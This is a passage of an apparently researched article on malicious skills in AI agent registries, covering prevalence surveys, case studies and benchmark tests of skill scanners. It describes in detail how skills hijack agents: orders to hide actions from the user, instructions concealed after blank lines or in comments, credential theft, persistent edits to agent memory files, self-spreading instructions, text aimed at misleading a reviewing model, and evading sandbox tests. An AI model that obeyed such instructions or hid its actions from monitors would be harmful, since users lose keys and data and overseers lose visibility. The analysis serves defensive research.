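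Unit 42 and ClawScan therefore agreed on what the skill did but disagreed about its purpose. Unit 42 thought it was presented as a financial adviser, while ClawScan considered it a tool for finding referral deals. A referral tool can be honest. For example, the skill that ashlexham describes in *Referralcodes Referral Referrals Finder* returns up to three offers when someone asks for a referral code or a sign-up bonus. Someone who asks which bank to use has not asked for referral offers, and may not realise that the answer comes from a list of paid links.

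A scanner would need facts from outside the skill to call MoneyRadar malicious, such as whether the agent tells the user about the commission and whether the publisher leaves out better products or favours those with higher commissions. The skill discloses the commission in SKILL.md, but the user may never open that file.

According to Unit 42, the website's domain had already appeared in paste-jacking campaigns, in which a web page secretly replaces the text that a visitor copies. ClawScan named the domain in its review but did not mention this history. A shared database of suspicious domains could have supplied that history.

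The domain is the best evidence against MoneyRadar. Unit 42 does not report that anyone received a harmful link or lost money, and the publisher's ability to change the list doesn't prove that they abused that ability.

### A token launch funded by agents

The skill "let's send it" was first released on 2 February, according to the directory entry *let's send it OpenClaw Skill*. It let agents and people pool money to launch a meme token, a cryptocurrency that trades mostly on popularity. Each launch had 40 places, each costing between 1.5 and 3 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. A full launch would raise 94 SOL.

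The ClawHub listing for *let's send it* described two safeguards. An escrow would hold the money until all the places were full, with refunds for everyone if they didn't fill. A vesting period would stop people from selling their tokens immediately after the launch. The listing's slogan was "Mechanics beat promises," but the skill contained no code, so a reviewer had only the publisher's word that these mechanics existed.

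Unit 42 describes a very different scheme:

1. Agents that had installed the skill sent SOL to a wallet that belonged to the operator.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the token before giving any to them. The price rose with each purchase, so the first buyer paid the least.
3. The token went on public sale on the website pump.fun, where outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for genuine interest.
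4. The operator sold at the higher price, and the later buyers were left with the losses.

Unit 42 calls the second step agentic front-running. Front-running means trading ahead of other people's orders that you know are coming. The whole scheme is a pump-and-dump, in which someone drives up an asset's price and then sells it to latecomers. The main victims would be buyers who had never installed the skill, so a scanner that checked only for harm to the skill's user would miss the harm to them.

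There is little public evidence for this. Unit 42 calls it a documented case, but it doesn't publish the transactions or identify any victims, and it describes part of the scheme only as something that could happen. ClawHub recorded about 1,500 downloads, but what appears to be its installation count was one. Although that count may be incomplete, it gives little support to the idea of a large network of agents.

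ClawScan had labelled "let's send it" suspicious with medium confidence, so Unit 42's conclusion that all five skills had passed existing detection tools isn't quite right. ClawHub showed a warning but still let people install the skill. ClawScan flagged it mainly because it did not properly declare the key it needed and required access to a cryptocurrency wallet without explaining how to protect the wallet. According to ClawScan, the skill otherwise appeared to do what it claimed.

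ClawScan also advised users to check the wallet and the escrow contract themselves. This was good advice, because the accusation of fraud depends on who could withdraw the money and whether the contract guaranteed refunds. An investigator might be able to establish both from Solana's public records. But nobody could know the order of purchases until a launch took place, so no scan on the day of publication could have confirmed the front-running.

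### Where selling ends and fraud begins

ClawHub's audits mainly check whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents match what a user would reasonably expect. This is a sensible way to catch a calculator that uploads private files. It works less well against a dishonest business whose skill matches its description, because the business may be lying about what happens on a website or in a wallet.

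A skill's subject doesn't show whether it is malicious either. pump.fun publishes its own skills for agents, so a scanner can't treat every token launch as a scam. A risky launch becomes fraud if the operator lies about the escrow or secretly buys first. Commission is also common on ordinary comparison websites. It becomes deceptive when the publisher hides it from people who would have chosen differently had they known.

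A registry can sometimes remove a skill without proving fraud. OpenClaw's undated *Acceptable Usage* page bans tools that spend money "without clear human approval". "Let's send it" invited agents to watch for launches and commit money when certain criteria were met, so it probably broke this rule even if the operator kept every promise. A reviewer could have seen that from the listing. The rules are less helpful with MoneyRadar because they prohibit deceptive payments and misleading claims about what a skill can do, but do not mention commissions.

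ClawHub already blocks some skills that are not malware in the usual sense. Koc describes a browser skill that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawScan labelled it malicious, although the person who installed it was not necessarily a victim. Koc compares this case to "potentially unwanted applications", a category that Microsoft keeps separate from malware. On the public evidence, MoneyRadar is closer to a potentially unwanted application than to an infostealer.

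ClawScan has no such category among its three verdicts. If other companies use its verdicts, they can't tell from the "malicious" label alone whether someone needs to change all their passwords or only look for a better bank.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The independent directory ClawKit still carried a copy of *letssendit*'s description, including the promises about escrow and refunds.

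## Surveys of the registries: how many skills are malicious and what they do

Five surveys from 2026 put the share of skills that are malicious anywhere from 0.16% to 18.5%. They differ less on what the malicious skills do. Most steal passwords and keys or bring in malware that does, while a small minority try to change how the agent behaves.

### Five surveys

Liu and colleagues did the strictest survey, running the suspicious skills and then reviewing the results by hand. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries. The researchers checked the 620 by hand and judged 400 to be malicious. They reported all 400 and were still awaiting confirmation from the registries when they wrote the paper.

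The antivirus company ESET examined the most skills, about 900,000, for its threat report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET considered more than 25,000 of them suspicious and blocked over 3,000 as malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) has the most recent figures, which cover 35,878 skills that people or programs had submitted to the service.

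| Survey | Date in 2026 | Source of the skills | Skills examined | Method of confirmation | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | SkillsMP and skills.rest | 98,380 | Test runs, then review by two researchers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | Scanner, then human review of some results | 76 (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Around March | Seven registries | 150,108 | Detector, then human review | 400 (0.27%) |
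| ESET, in Palmer | First half of the year | Public repositories | About 900,000 | ESET's own verdicts | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| VirusTotal | October | Submissions to VirusTotal | 35,878 | Automated analysis | 6,637 (18.5%) |

### Why the rates differ

VirusTotal's 18.5% describes the skills submitted to it, not the contents of any registry. People often upload a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, and researchers upload malware they have found elsewhere. This mattered less in February. VirusTotal's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026) gives a total of more than 3,016 packages analysed by 9 February, roughly as many as ClawHub then listed. October's total of 35,878 is only about half the number that ClawHub alone listed in June, so it covers only a selection of skills, probably with a disproportionate share of malicious ones.

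Removals also change the rate, sometimes within days. Koi's 12% for ClawHub dates from 1 February, before the maintainers' first big clean-up, and Snyk's 1.9% from just after it. By the time Snyk published, only eight of its 76 malicious skills were still available, or 0.2% of the skills it had scanned, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found on other registries. Part of the drop from 12% is also due to Snyk's reviewers checking only some of the skills that its malicious-code detector had flagged, which made up 5.3% of ClawHub.

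Duplicates can raise or lower the measured rate of malicious skills. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted the skill again if the attacker republished it under another name or account. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before they started. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of their 157 malicious skills to a single publisher, who made them all from one template. Without that publisher, the study's rate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

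The measured rate also depends on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during a short test run and both reviewers thought it at least probably malicious. They later re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that about eight were real attacks that took several sessions to become apparent. If the other candidates were similar, the survey missed about 80 malicious skills, and the true rate was nearer 0.24%.

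In the same check, about 385 of the 413 skills contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that wait for some condition, which never arose in the test. The researchers did not establish how many of these skills would have done harm. If all of them would have, the rate would be about 4%. That is very unlikely, since plenty of ordinary software also waits for a condition, but the true rate could still be well above 0.16%.

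The surveys use different definitions of "malicious". Some of the skills ESET found were openly offered to criminals as attack tools. These are dangerous, but the person who installs one is not the victim. Others advertised legitimate features for red teaming (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems) but could also steal credentials and take lasting control of a machine. VirusTotal's count includes some harmless demonstrations, such as a skill that makes the agent open the calculator. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, excluded most of the penetration-testing tools that their test runs had flagged.

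### Snyk's 36%

In its headline, Snyk counted flawed skills as malicious and reported "Prompt Injection in 36%" of skills, although the table in the same article gives 2.6% for prompt injection on ClawHub. The 36% is the share of skills with at least one finding in any of eight categories, most of which describe risky design.

The most common finding, at 17.7%, was that a skill fetches content that strangers may have written, as any skill that summarises the news must. The same check flagged nine of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, which Snyk treated as legitimate. Another 8.7% of ClawHub's skills had direct access to money, which any payment skill needs. Both findings are useful to know before installing a skill, but neither is evidence of its author's intentions.

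Three of the eight categories concern likely attacks: prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Snyk rates these as critical, and 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical finding, which is still seven times the share that Snyk confirmed as malicious.

Wang and colleagues repeat this mistake in a research paper, writing that Snyk documented "1,467 malicious payloads in ClawHub", 19 times the number Snyk confirmed. Other figures could be misread in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a scan with a tool from the network company Cisco that rated 10.7% as critical. Neither the study nor the scan checked whether the skills' authors intended harm.

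### The likely range

The best estimate is that between one in 600 and one in 300 skills in the large indexes are malicious. The rates from the surveys by Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and ESET all fall in that range, despite their different methods. The rate in the sandbox study by Chen and colleagues was a little higher, at 83 malicious skills among 17,022, or about one in 200. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the indexes overlap, so the surveys probably examined many of the same skills.

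Even a rate of one in 300 adds up to thousands of malicious skills. Palmer reports that the number ESET blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the period it studied. The registries were also growing quickly, so it is unclear whether the rate rose as well. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in the year, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

Hardly anyone picks skills at random. None of the 100 popular skills from skills.sh had a critical finding in Snyk's scan, so people who stuck to well-known skills in February faced a much lower risk than average, while anyone searching ClawHub for a cryptocurrency tool that week faced a much higher one. Popularity is a good guide only when a registry's download counts are accurate, and ClawHub's were easy to inflate at the time.

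### What the skills do

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of behaviour, sorting the malicious features of their 157 skills into six attack stages. The typical skill covered three stages, so most skills appear in several rows of this table.

| What the skill did | Skills | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code from elsewhere or injected commands | 118 | 75% |
| Manipulated the agent or took excessive access | 109 | 69% |
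| Collected passwords, keys or access tokens | 107 | 68% |
| Sent data to an outside address | 90 | 57% |
| Disguised its code or instructions | 25 | 16% |
| Searched the computer for sensitive files | 12 | 8% |

The researchers found two main types of attacker. The first, which they call data thieves, accounted for 110 skills. These skills download and run an outside script, and often also collect credentials. For example, a workflow tool called Flow Nexus searched the folders where programmers keep login keys and cloud passwords, and sent what it found to an address disguised as an analytics service.

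The publisher of the 85 template skills belongs to this group. Each skill imitated a different brand, and the brands came from 15 industries, including finance and health care. All 85 skills contained the same 26 lines of text, which included the promise "Your credentials, your choice", an assurance that the skill never transmitted credentials, and an instruction for the agent to run a script from the attacker's server.

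Sixteen skills were of the second type, agent hijackers, which are meant to override the agent's instructions and rarely run outside code. One, called AI Truthfulness Enforcer, was disguised as a safety tool and contained rules described as impossible to bypass. Another eight skills combined both approaches.

Few of the 157 skills needed to search the computer or disguise their code. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the access that skills have from the start.

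### Code or text

The sources seem to disagree about whether the harm is in code. Snyk reports that all of its confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, while VirusTotal reports that 62% of its malicious skills contained none. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the malicious features in SKILL.md and under 9% in scripts.

The difference is mostly in labeling. Many malicious skills include a harmful command in the text of SKILL.md for the user or the agent to run. Snyk's scanner labels such a command malicious code, while Liu and colleagues record it under the file where they found it. VirusTotal's 62% covers skills whose harmful part is a plain-language instruction.

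Definitions of "prompt injection" also vary. Snyk found it in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills, but *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is nearly absent from the 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub. Snyk's example of prompt injection is a fake ClawHub tool with a fake prerequisite, the trick used throughout ClawHavoc. *MalSkillBench* classes the same trick as malware delivery. The two groups were partly describing the same skills, so anyone who compares their figures without the definitions will wrongly conclude that attackers changed their methods completely.

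### Orders to hide things from the user

The title of the paper by Liu and colleagues, "Do Not Mention This to the User", refers to secrecy instructions, which appear in several of their cases. The researchers labelled 20 such instructions in all. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a copy of every message with multiple recipients, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation. A skill for the workplace chat service Slack banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

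Some of these orders come with an excuse. VirusTotal describes four skills named "api-helper" that have the agent send all its keys to an outside address for "credential rotation verification". The instructions also forbid mentioning the address, on the grounds that it might confuse the user.

VirusTotal does not try to count these orders for secrecy, because words like "silently" also appear in legitimate skills, for instance to spare the user routine messages, and simple rules could not separate the two uses. This is a good reason to distrust any precise percentage for such orders.

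VirusTotal found 90 skills, or 1.4% of the malicious ones, that hid the harmful instruction itself from a human reviewer. In 56 of these, the instruction came after a long run of blank lines, so a reader could easily think the file had ended. Another 28 put it in a comment that web pages don't display but the agent reads, and six used invisible characters. In most of the other malicious skills, a person who read the whole file would have seen the harmful part but might not have recognised it, since attackers often write these steps to look routine.

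### Changes that outlast the skill

Deleting a skill removes its folder but does not undo changes the skill may have made elsewhere. Ordinary malware makes some of the same changes. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a weather skill, "evilweather", whose setup command shows the weather in London and then adds the attacker's key to the keys the machine accepts for remote login. If the machine allows remote logins, the attacker no longer needs the agent or the skill, but many of the stripped-down environments where people run agents do not allow them.

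Other changes affect the agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps its long-term instructions in text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and AGENTS.md its working rules, and the agent reads both every time it runs. The installer for a skill called "devinism", which presents itself as "the first AI religion", adds reminders of its teachings to both files, and these reminders remain after the user deletes the skill.

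VirusTotal calls this a cognitive rootkit. An ordinary rootkit is malware that hides deep in the operating system and survives a normal clean-up, whereas this one hides in the text that shapes the agent's decisions. It doesn't need to keep a suspicious program running, so tools that look for one find nothing. Devinism is presented as harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to add an instruction for the agent to run commands without asking.

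The comparison is imperfect because a real rootkit can tamper with the tools that people use to look for it, whereas SOUL.md is a plain file that anyone can open and correct. But people have to know that the file needs checking, and a line in it may look innocent. One skill in VirusTotal's October collection had the agent save a note that it had unread replies on a social site for agents. The note contains nothing harmful, but it gives the agent a reason to keep returning to the site.

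A skill can also change the agent program's settings. Guo and colleagues describe "project-init", which adds a hook, a command that the program runs automatically at a set moment. This hook fetches and runs code from the attacker at the start of each session, even if the user never touches the skill again. Liu and colleagues found a skill that sent all of the agent's requests to its language model through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and document.

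These cases seem to be rare. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, only six attacked the agent program itself in such ways. VirusTotal gives no count for changes to memory files, because legitimate skills mention those files too. Still, anyone who removes a malicious skill should also check the memory files and the agent's settings. VirusTotal recommends that agent programs block skills from editing these files without the user's explicit approval.

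### Instructions to spread

VirusTotal's other new term is "semantic worm". A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually through a software flaw. A semantic worm is text that contains instructions to pass it on and is read by an agent that can follow them.

A skill called "wake-up" invites agents to join a "collective consciousness". It instructs the agent to recruit others and tracks who referred whom, like a pyramid scheme. It also adds a file that makes the agent contact the project's server every four hours for updates and new instructions. VirusTotal thinks it is probably an art project or a social experiment. But whoever runs the server could send every member a harmful instruction, and an agent used at work might start recommending the skill to colleagues.

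The skill spreads only if the agent obeys and the next agent, or its owner, accepts the invitation. VirusTotal gives no figure for how many did, so the word "worm" suggests more than VirusTotal observed. Guo and colleagues found similar instructions in two skills, "moltbookagent" and "publish-dist", which tell the agent to collect other agents' system prompts and spread something called Project Exodus to those agents. The researchers do not report that it spread either.

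Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built ClawWorm, a laboratory attack that replicates itself among OpenClaw agents and completes the whole infection cycle without human help. This is good evidence that a self-spreading attack on agents is possible, but the surveys contain no case of one succeeding outside an experiment.

### Whether this is a new kind of malware

Guo and colleagues make the best case that malicious skills mostly use established methods of attack. Of the 703 malicious skills they studied, 607 (86%) used a fake prerequisite. In the same sample, 609 delivered malware, and most of the others stole credentials or data or tried to gain more control of the computer. Criminals have done all of this through npm and PyPI for years. The researchers conclude that most of the sample is supply-chain abuse adapted to skills, "not a new class of attack".

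Attackers have also borrowed code directly from earlier malware. The code that lets an attacker control the computer through the fake calculator is almost identical to code in an earlier malicious package on PyPI, and differs mainly in the address it connects to. In February, VirusTotal similarly described the techniques in its own examples as old ideas in a new delivery mechanism.

Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. That figure probably understates the variety of attacks. Guo and colleagues started from published reports of malicious skills and then looked for more from the same accounts, so the sample favours large campaigns that were already known. Two accounts supplied 569 of the skills. If none of the 12 came from those accounts, the 12 make up 9% of the remaining 134 skills, close to the 10% share that agent hijackers had in the survey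 by Liu and colleagues.

Unit 42 argues that malicious skills differ from threats on npm and PyPI because they hijack the agent's instructions, and so can get around technical limits that hold back conventional malware. This is only partly convincing, because much of the advantage comes from the wide access that people give their agents. Hijacking an agent's instructions does not remove a sandbox's restrictions, and an agent without access to the user's files can't send them to an attacker.

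Liu and colleagues argue that malicious skills take little expertise to make, because an attacker can write one in plain language, much like a phishing email, whereas an attack through a browser extension requires programming. They also argue that malicious skills became as sophisticated in three months as malicious browser extensions did in several years. The first point is sound, but the second relies on a scale of sophistication that the researchers devised themselves and on a sample in which one publisher's template accounts for more than half the skills.

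The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are looking at different parts of the attack. Malicious skills steal the same things and use the same kinds of malware as older attacks, but the way they deliver it is partly new. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, while a skill can act in the middle of a task, when reading a password looks like part of logging in and running a program looks like part of setting up a tool. Only attacks on the agent's own memory, goals and settings have no real equivalent in package registries, and they are a small minority of known cases.

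Existing threat intelligence should therefore help against most malicious skills, since an infostealer has the same hash and contacts the same server however it reached the victim. It helps much less against skills like one that VirusTotal reported in October, which looks up World Health Organization statistics. After 733 blank lines, its file contains an instruction to give the incidence of malaria in Nigeria as zero, whatever the data show. VirusTotal mentions no malware or attacker's server, so defenders would have little to search for except the wording of the instruction.

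## Tests of skill scanners: what they catch and what they miss

Scanners built for ordinary malware miss many malicious skills, because the harmful part is often plain English. Scanners that also use a language model catch far more, but many also flag a lot of harmless skills. Running a skill in a sandbox gives better evidence of what it does, although a test run can't trigger everything the skill might do. Malicious skills are so rare that even an accurate scanner can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

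### Why methods made for malware fail

A file hash no longer matches once a skill is edited, and a signature needs recurring code, which a skill may not have. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 93 malicious skills whose harmful content is mostly written in ordinary language. Cisco's scanner caught 7 of them with its fixed rules alone and 90 when a language model also read the text.

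An attack can also be split across several files that each look harmless. Wang and colleagues describe a skill for fixing remote-access problems in which SKILL.md has the agent prepare a "diagnostic bundle", a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud keys to it, and a script uploads it. A scanner has to connect all three files to detect the theft.

Sometimes the harmful part isn't in the skill's folder, as with ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites. After a skill passes review, an attacker can also change what it downloads.

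Whether an action is harmful may depend on the user's task. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. It logs in to the ClawCall service by sending a key that the service issued. The skill was blocked as malicious, although this is an ordinary way to log in. Sending someone else's key to the same address could be theft.

A language model can take this context into account, but the skill's own text can mislead it. Wang and colleagues warn that a skill may contain instructions aimed at the reviewing model or an innocent-sounding description. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a video-summary skill used the ClawHavoc trick of telling users to paste a script from an outside site into their terminal. DeepSeek-V4 accepted this as a normal installation step.

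### The largest comparison

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to compare scanners on the same skills. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, including the 703 real ones from ClawHub. For most of the others, the researchers had a language model without its usual safety refusals write attacks into copies of harmless skills. They then ran each of these 3,757 skills with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept 3,214. They recorded the harmful action for most attacks that used code. For attacks made only of text, a second language model judged whether the agent had obeyed the attack or recognised and refused it.

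The researchers also included 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed were harmless because the skills had passed ClawHub's checks. The table shows five of the 12 scanner configurations they tested.

| Scanner | Caught, all 3,944 malicious skills | Caught, 703 real ones | False alarms among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | Over 90% | 937 (23%) |
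| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (37%) |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (16%) |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

VirusTotal scored well on the real skills but poorly on the whole set. Most of the real skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99% of those, but it caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials. Its score on the real skills may also overstate how well it would detect a new campaign, because those skills came from published reports and antivirus companies had probably had time to add them to their databases.

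In Guo and colleagues' own results, Sentry caught 97.6% of the prompt-injection skills, which contradicts their claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Tencent's scanner was weaker on prompt injection, catching 75% of those attacks compared with 99% of the attacks that relied on code. It caught only 36% of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers.

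Sentry's main problem is that it flagged nearly a quarter of the popular skills. A few of the 937 it flagged may have been malicious, since ClawHub's checks miss some attacks and its download counts were easy to inflate, but malicious skills are unlikely to make up more than a small part of the total.

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools made for related problems, such as finding malicious software packages or detecting prompt injection in chatbots. These tools either missed most malicious skills or flagged nearly every skill. One, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark.

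### What fixed rules can't catch

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined how much a scanner can catch without using a language model. They made 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack, mostly by inserting harmful code or text into real, harmless skills, and added 2,000 harmless skills for comparison.

Their scanner gives each skill a risk score from 0 to 100, based on five checks:

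- dangerous commands and references to password files
- unusual patterns of data that may be encrypted or hidden code
- a route by which a secret could reach the internet
- unusual combinations of software libraries
- differences between what the skill says it can do and what its code does

At the researchers' threshold of 25 points, the scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills. It caught 26 of 28 that sent data to an attacker, but only 5 of 12 prompt injections, all 5 of which contained code.

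The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. Deleting someone's project folder uses the same command as clearing out temporary files, so none of the five checks raised the score. Eleven skills are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a scanner that normally caught a fifth of such attacks could miss all 11 by chance. Still, any scanner that looks only at the command would have the same problem.

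The scanner also caught just eight of 29 skills that fetched a script from elsewhere. This may matter more in practice than the file-destruction result, because fetching outside code is one of the most common things real malicious skills do.

Chen, Ji and colleagues then scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills. They read the highest-scoring files and found that most belonged to legitimate security tools, such as virus scanners, which naturally mention many dangerous commands.

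### Combining rules with a language model

MalSkills, the detector that Wang and colleagues used in their survey, has three stages:

1. Fixed rules and a language model list the sensitive operations in the skill's files, such as reading a password or contacting a server.
2. The program links operations that use the same data. In the remote-access example, this connects the cloud keys to the upload.
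3. More rules and a language model judge whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged five of the harmless ones. When the researchers removed the language model from the last stage, the false alarms rose to 49. When they removed the rules from the first stage, MalSkills caught only 27 malicious skills. In this test, the rules therefore found most of the evidence, and the language model was needed to interpret it.

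MalSkills's results also depended on the language model it used. Across the five models tested, it caught 70 to 95 of the malicious skills and raised five to 24 false alarms.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way, using models small enough for a company to run itself, so it doesn't have to send private code to an outside service. Fixed rules collect the evidence. The small model infers from SKILL.md what the skill is for and what access it should need, then compares the evidence with that purpose.

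On MalSkillBench, SkillLite caught 87% of malicious skills with 5% false alarms, and took about 27 seconds per skill. One of its steps works out a skill's purpose. On another benchmark, SkillLite caught 96% of malicious skills with this step and 29% without it.

SkillLite did less well on the 157 real malicious skills from the survey by Liu and colleagues, catching 74%. Ou and colleagues say the skills it missed mostly did things that seemed to fit their stated purpose.

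Some of those misses may not have been mistakes, because a scanner's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the researchers use. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and judged 95 malicious, 34 harmless, and the other 28 either risky without bad intent or impossible to judge. If they are right, the survey's rate of confirmed malicious skills falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%. Both groups looked for signs of intent, so their disagreement also shows how hard intent is to judge, even for people who read the whole skill.

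### Warnings that scanners dismiss

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best was skill-vetter, itself a skill, which guides a coding agent through a security review. With the language model Qwen3.6, it caught 93% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills but wrongly blocked 31% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's fixed rules, which are only one of the registry's checks, blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7% of the malicious ones.

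The researchers then read the scanners' reports and logs to find out why the scanners had missed malicious skills. The scanners that used a language model had often found the harmful part. Depending on the scanner, between 64% and 90% of the misses happened because the scanner rated the problem as too minor or dismissed it during review.

Skill-vetter most often approved harmful skills because their folders contained no code to carry out the harmful instructions. This is a poor reason to approve a skill, since an agent can carry out the instructions itself. Skill-vetter also detected the hook in "project-init" that fetches outside code, but it only advised users to remove the hook or check the code. Tencent's scanner found instructions to bias company valuations but dismissed them as a compliance issue.

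Scanners often raised false alarms because they treated ordinary access as an attack. More than a third of the wrong findings that Yang and colleagues examined were about keys, settings or local files. Nearly half of these flagged normal uses of a service, such as logging in or sending data where the user had asked. Scanners also blocked some skills because they couldn't read all the files, which is a reason for further checks but not evidence of malice.

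Better instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address them and tested the new version on new skills from MalSkillBench. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms among 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to nine, and missed attacks fell from 11 to six out of 150. But with Qwen3.6, the overall result on a different benchmark was slightly worse.

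The same scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each scan three times with Qwen3.6, using skills from the survey by Liu and colleagues. Tencent's scanner changed its verdict on 64% of them and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 57%. The scanners' overall scores changed much less, because many of the changes cancelled out. A single clean result from either scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

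### Judging a skill by what it does

Dynamic analysis avoids some of these problems because it looks at what a skill does. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are right, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A language model scored 0.70 when it only read the skill, and 0.85 when it also had a record of a test run. Adding the results of static scanning raised the score to 0.89. This full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones.

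Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, present a dynamic detector called SkillDetonate. It works like this:

1. An agent uses the skill in a sandbox.
2. If the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as one that holds login keys, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents.
3. SkillDetonate follows the marked data through files, programs and the agent's own text. It can do this even if a program encodes or encrypts the data.
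4. It raises an alert if the data goes to an unapproved address. It also raises one if the skill changes files outside the permitted folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate has the agent carry those out too.

SkillDetonate keeps false alarms down by tracking where data goes. When Ji and colleagues turned off the tracking, the tool caught almost as many attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%. This happened because many harmless skills read a private file and also use the internet, and without tracking the tool could not detect whether the file's contents had left the computer.

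On its main benchmark, SkillDetonate caught 97% of malicious skills with 2% false alarms. In a second test, it caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills from ClawHub. The test drew on the 703 real skills in MalSkillBench but left out 81 whose harmful behaviour could not be reproduced in the sandbox. Counting those 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 78%.

Cisco's scanner caught 99% of these real skills in their original form, while SkillDetonate caught 88%. Ji and colleagues label the Cisco scanner static, but it ran thousands of words per skill through a language model, so they probably tested the version that uses one. SkillDetonate is harder to evade, however. Ji and colleagues found that disguising malicious skills without changing what they do got most of them past static scanners but barely changed SkillDetonate's results.

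### What a test run can miss

SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds to test each skill. At that speed, one sandbox would need about four months to test 70,000 skills, roughly the number on ClawHub in June. A hundred sandboxes could do it in a little over a day, which is manageable for a large registry. A volunteer project would find it harder, especially because every update needs another test.

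Dormant behaviour is a more serious problem. In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to detect. Other skills needed a server that was no longer running or an account the researchers hadn't set up. A few ran past the 15-minute limit. Attackers can also design a skill to run harmlessly when it appears to be in a test.

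The result also depends on the test task. A skill for preparing tax returns might steal data only when someone gives it a real return. If the tester only asks it to explain a tax rule, it will look harmless. Ji and colleagues suggest running each skill several times with different requests and in more realistic surroundings. This would catch more attacks, but each extra run adds to the cost, and no set of tasks can cover everything users might ask.

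The choice of agent also affects test results. Chen, Ji and colleagues ran malicious skills with two language models and planted a fake secret for the skills to steal. The secret leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This isn't a fair ranking, because the two models didn't run the same set of skills and both are now old. Still, the results suggest that a cautious agent, while protecting its user, can make a malicious skill look harmless to testers by refusing to follow the skill's instructions.

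Truong-Le and colleagues partly address this by recording the actions that the agent refused or the sandbox blocked. Such an action counts as evidence if the system can trace it to an instruction in the skill, even though nothing harmful happened. They still warn that a clean test run isn't enough to call a skill harmless.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that a registry has 30,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious. That is one in 300, at the upper end of the likely range from the surveys. A scanner with SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate on real skills and 2% false-alarm rate would give these results:

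- It would flag 87 of the 100 malicious skills and miss 13.
- It would also flag 2% of the 29,900 harmless skills, which is 598.
- Of the 685 alerts, 87 would be right, or about one in eight.

The scanner would still be very useful, because people could review 685 skills instead of 30,000. But a registry that automatically removed every skill the scanner flagged would take down about seven legitimate skills for every malicious one.

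The false-alarm rate matters because nearly all the skills are harmless. If Sentry performed as it did in MalSkillBench, the same registry would get 98 correct alerts and about 7,000 false ones. VirusTotal's results on real skills would give 88 correct alerts and about 30 false ones, though it would miss most attacks that don't deliver malware. It makes sense for a registry to block skills automatically only when a scanner with very few false alarms flags them, and to have a person review other alerts.

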